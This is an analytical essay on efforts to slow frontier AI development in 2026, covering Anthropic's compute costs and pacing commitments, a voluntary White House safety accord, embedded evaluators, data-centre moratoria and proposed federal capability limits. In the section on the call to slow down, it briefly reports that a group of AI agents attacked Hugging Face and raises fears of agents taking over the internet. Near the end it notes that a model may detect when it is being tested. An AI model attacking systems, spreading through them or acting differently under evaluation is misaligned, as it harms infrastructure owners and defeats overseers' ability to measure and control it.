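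Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic's five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver everything. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was equivalent to about $46 billion a year, so revenue would have to more than double just to cover those bills.

But the contracts that require Anthropic to pay for chips don't require it to train stronger models on them, and a short slowdown costs fairly little money when chips are scarce. In the first half of 2026, at most 27% of Anthropic's spending on compute went to serving customers, and at least 66% went to training, research and internal use. Anthropic also told investors that customers wanted more compute than it had, so it could have moved chips from research to customers and probably earned more money, at least for a while.

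A longer delay would be more expensive. Rivals could release better models and take Anthropic's customers, so a common limit would cost each company less than slowing down alone. The chip shortage may also end. Broadcom's equipment should start arriving in 2027, and Anthropic warns that profit margins could shrink as new hardware arrives before the revenue to pay for it. A developer with idle chips and large bills would find it much harder to postpone a new model than Anthropic did in 2026.

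### The call to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei wrote that he had changed his mind about the speed of AI progress because AI had begun to accelerate its own development and because a group of agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet by infecting computers and controlling them remotely.

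His plan had three steps. First, each developer would accept embedded evaluators like those now working at Anthropic. Second, developers in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with governments helping where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democracies would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

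Sam Altman agreed and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, according to The Indian Express. Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella also backed evaluators and "deliberate pacing". Business Standard's editorial *Pacing the AI frontier* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, signalled his agreement too. It doubts that the executives' enthusiasm will last, given how much money has been invested.

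Mark Zuckerberg objected to an industry-wide slowdown because he thought companies already had strong incentives to make AI safe. He said Meta had delayed its own Muse agent over safety concerns without demanding that its rivals do the same. That delay is evidence that companies sometimes hold back products voluntarily, but not much evidence about whether they hold back internal research.

Trump rejected the idea more bluntly when he telephoned Nvidia's then chief executive, Jensen Huang, during an event and Huang put him on speakerphone. "The whole thing is a hoax," Trump told the audience about fears of an AI takeover, and he repeated his warning that a slowdown would help China. Huang was more moderate, saying companies should slow down if they believe their own systems are becoming uncontrollable.

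### Safety promises and more data centres

On 29 September Trump met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia at the White House, where they all signed an agreement on voluntary safety controls. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. The companies also promised to work to keep their systems from hacking or accessing other systems in unintended ways.

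The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", sets no limit on the pace of development but does mention possible future laws. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety.

Trump used the same occasion to repeat his support for building data centres quickly. He said the companies would make large contributions to the communities around the data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The administration was therefore asking companies to be more careful while helping them get the computing power to move faster. Those aims can coexist if safety work grows along with computing power, but the accord doesn't require that.

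Public opinion was less favourable to the industry. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 55% of respondents said slowing AI development would be good, and 73% worried that companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm. But MAGA Inc., a fundraising committee that supports Trump, got some of its biggest personal donations of 2025 from people who run or invest in AI companies. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave it $25 million. Politicians can therefore win votes by restraining AI, but they may lose donations from the industry if they do.

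### What the companies actually delayed

The Indian Express reports that after its security incidents, OpenAI temporarily slowed its scaling, paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run and tightened the controls on its research environments. Because the pause affected the development of stronger models rather than a product launch, it is the kind of restraint that sceptics say competition makes impossible.

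Anthropic has postponed its next pretraining run from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz). The company also held back the general release of some new models, but it kept selling new products. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after the September essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out ten days before the company went public.

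The blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*, from Tech Trenches, points out that outsiders never saw Anthropic's original schedule and have to take its word for the delay. The sceptical writer still believes the company postponed something, because Anthropic had already mentioned the delay in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, and false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk.

On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026) attributes the shorter voluntary period to pressure from investors and competitors.

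A 14-day wait per model is very little. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*) imagines six more generations of Claude after recursive self-improvement takes off. Waiting 14 days for each would add up to 84 days, and the real delay would be shorter because researchers could keep using the previous model. Waiting 60 to 90 days for each would add up to roughly 12 to 18 months, much closer to the extra year or two that Amodei wanted in September.

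Embedded evaluators could make such promises easier to check. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) says that six METR staff have access similar to that of employees. It also says that the company can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations, each with its own scope.

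The blogger thezvi welcomes the commitment in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but says that in practice the companies haven't given evaluators everything that "employee-like access" implies, partly to protect their intellectual property. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei's essay doesn't assign anyone to check the 14-day wait. An evaluator with access to the logs of which jobs used the new model could check this fairly easily, but someone would still have to decide what counts as safety research.

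### What investors thought

Share price moves after the two essays are not convincing evidence that markets will punish or reward companies that slow down. Technology shares fell after the September essay, which suggests that investors dislike restraint, but WPXI reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to close at $106.45 on the day of the November essay.

Investors had several other reasons to buy Anthropic that Monday. MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes at the end of the day, so funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares. The price had risen about 11% on Friday and was up more than 3% before trading opened on Monday, according to EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI's Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026). Several brokers had just recommended the stock, and bargain hunters had been buying since it fell below its IPO price, according to CFi.CN's *AI安全框架与MSCI纳入提振Anthropic股价*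 (2026). Investors could also have read about the delay earlier, in the October prospectus.

The September fall is just as hard to interpret, because high interest rates were also unsettling markets that autumn. In any case, the two essays posed different threats to investors. A slowdown across the industry could reduce sales for every chipmaker and cloud company, while Anthropic postponed one training run and kept all its orders in place. The price rise is good evidence that a listed company can delay a model by six weeks without its shares collapsing, but it is almost no evidence about a delay of a year.

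### Stopping construction

Some campaigners would rather stop the data centres themselves. Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on building them in December 2025, and some American counties have stopped approving new sites. Congress's December 2026 law, however, makes data centres faster to approve and harder to challenge in court.

Construction limits have some advantages as a safety tool. A half-built campus is much easier to see than an overly ambitious training run. Limiting construction also reduces the stock of chips that developers could suddenly use when a slowdown ends. Stopping a project before anyone orders the chips costs lenders much less than idling the chips afterwards.

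A local moratorium mostly moves construction elsewhere. A developer that can't build in one county can try another or go to a Gulf state with cheap energy. A national freeze would be harder to avoid but slow to take effect. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that a typical American project takes about two years from approval to first operation, so if approvals stopped now, some sites would still be opening until the end of 2028. Developers could also keep improving their algorithms and training frontier models on existing chips.

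Most local opposition to data centres is about their effects on the neighbourhood, not dangerous AI. The Straits Times describes objections to electricity demand and higher utility bills, among other effects. Companies can address these objections by spending money. Anthropic, for example, has promised to pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centres, though it is still working out what to do about capacity it leases in existing ones. If the company keeps household bills down, some opponents may drop their objections even though its models are as dangerous as before.

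*Taking AI Safety Seriously* (Hauser, 2026) argues that people who truly fear human extinction should accept blunt measures and their side effects, just as firefighters knock down part of a building to contain a fire. This is a fair challenge to anyone who expects catastrophe but rejects a moratorium because it would inconvenience hospitals. But the measure still has to contain the danger. A national freeze on large AI sites, combined with limits on training, might do that, but a patchwork of county bans almost certainly wouldn't.

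### Limiting capability by law

A limit on capability addresses the danger more directly. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability. The group has proposed international coordination but suggests it may be good to start with domestic regulation.

Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. None is law, but each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model, but like many existing rules, it could miss prototypes that a company never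 releases.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to pacing AI development, because it would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It is still a discussion draft, with one Republican supporter, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If Anthropic's models keep improving at the doubled pace METR measured, they will improve as much in those 18 months as they previously did in three years.

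Unlike a moratorium, a capability limit spares ordinary AI users. It is also harder to escape by building abroad, because American law can bind an American developer wherever its chips are. But officials can't yet measure dangerous capabilities as reliably as they can count data centres, especially if a model can detect that it is being tested. A limit on compute for capability research could serve as a rougher substitute.

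In his November essay, Amodei supports legislation of this kind and lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing. He would let the government block a model's training or release if it reaches a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. He still rejects a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

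Anthropic's lobbying had been more cautious. Tech Trenches describes a draft bill that the company had promoted in Congress and that became public in October. It would have let the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It would also have overridden some state safety rules, though an Anthropic policy lead soon said the company would revise that part. In November Amodei wrote that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas. The essay may reflect a real change of position, but the next bill the company supports will give legislators better evidence of one.

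### Are large listed companies easier to regulate?

This investment could plausibly make AI easier to control. A company with a $30 billion campus in Texas can't quietly move it to avoid a law. It also has far more to lose from a lawsuit or a revoked permit than a start-up does. Thousands of small developers with rented chips would be much harder to supervise.

A company that lists on the stock market takes on a legal duty to tell investors the truth. In its prospectus, Anthropic disclosed how it divides its spending on compute and warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This information is useful to regulators as well as investors. Disclosure has limits, though. The October filing redacted the total for some long-term commitments, and investors mainly need to know about risks to the company, which can differ from risks to everyone else.

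Altman said OpenAI would delay going public until it could "make confident safety decisions", which suggests he thinks a listing makes caution harder. But OpenAI was reportedly also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Those investors want growth too, so staying private only partly protects OpenAI from pressure to grow.

Having more to lose makes a company more careful about safety only if it believes the government will act. The more banks and pension funds depend on AI companies, the more reluctant officials may be to impose a penalty that could put one of those companies out of business. Small developers also struggle more than large ones with the cost of mandatory testing and waiting periods, so regulation could reduce the number of companies and give those that remain even more political influence.

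Large companies are easier to inspect than small ones, but not necessarily easier to stop. A government that wants the power to slow them down would do better to establish it before the chips now on order arrive. Lenders and suppliers could then write terms for a possible pause into new contracts, including who would pay for idle chips. If the government waits until the data centres are full and the debts are due, a pause could put banks at risk as well as AI companies.
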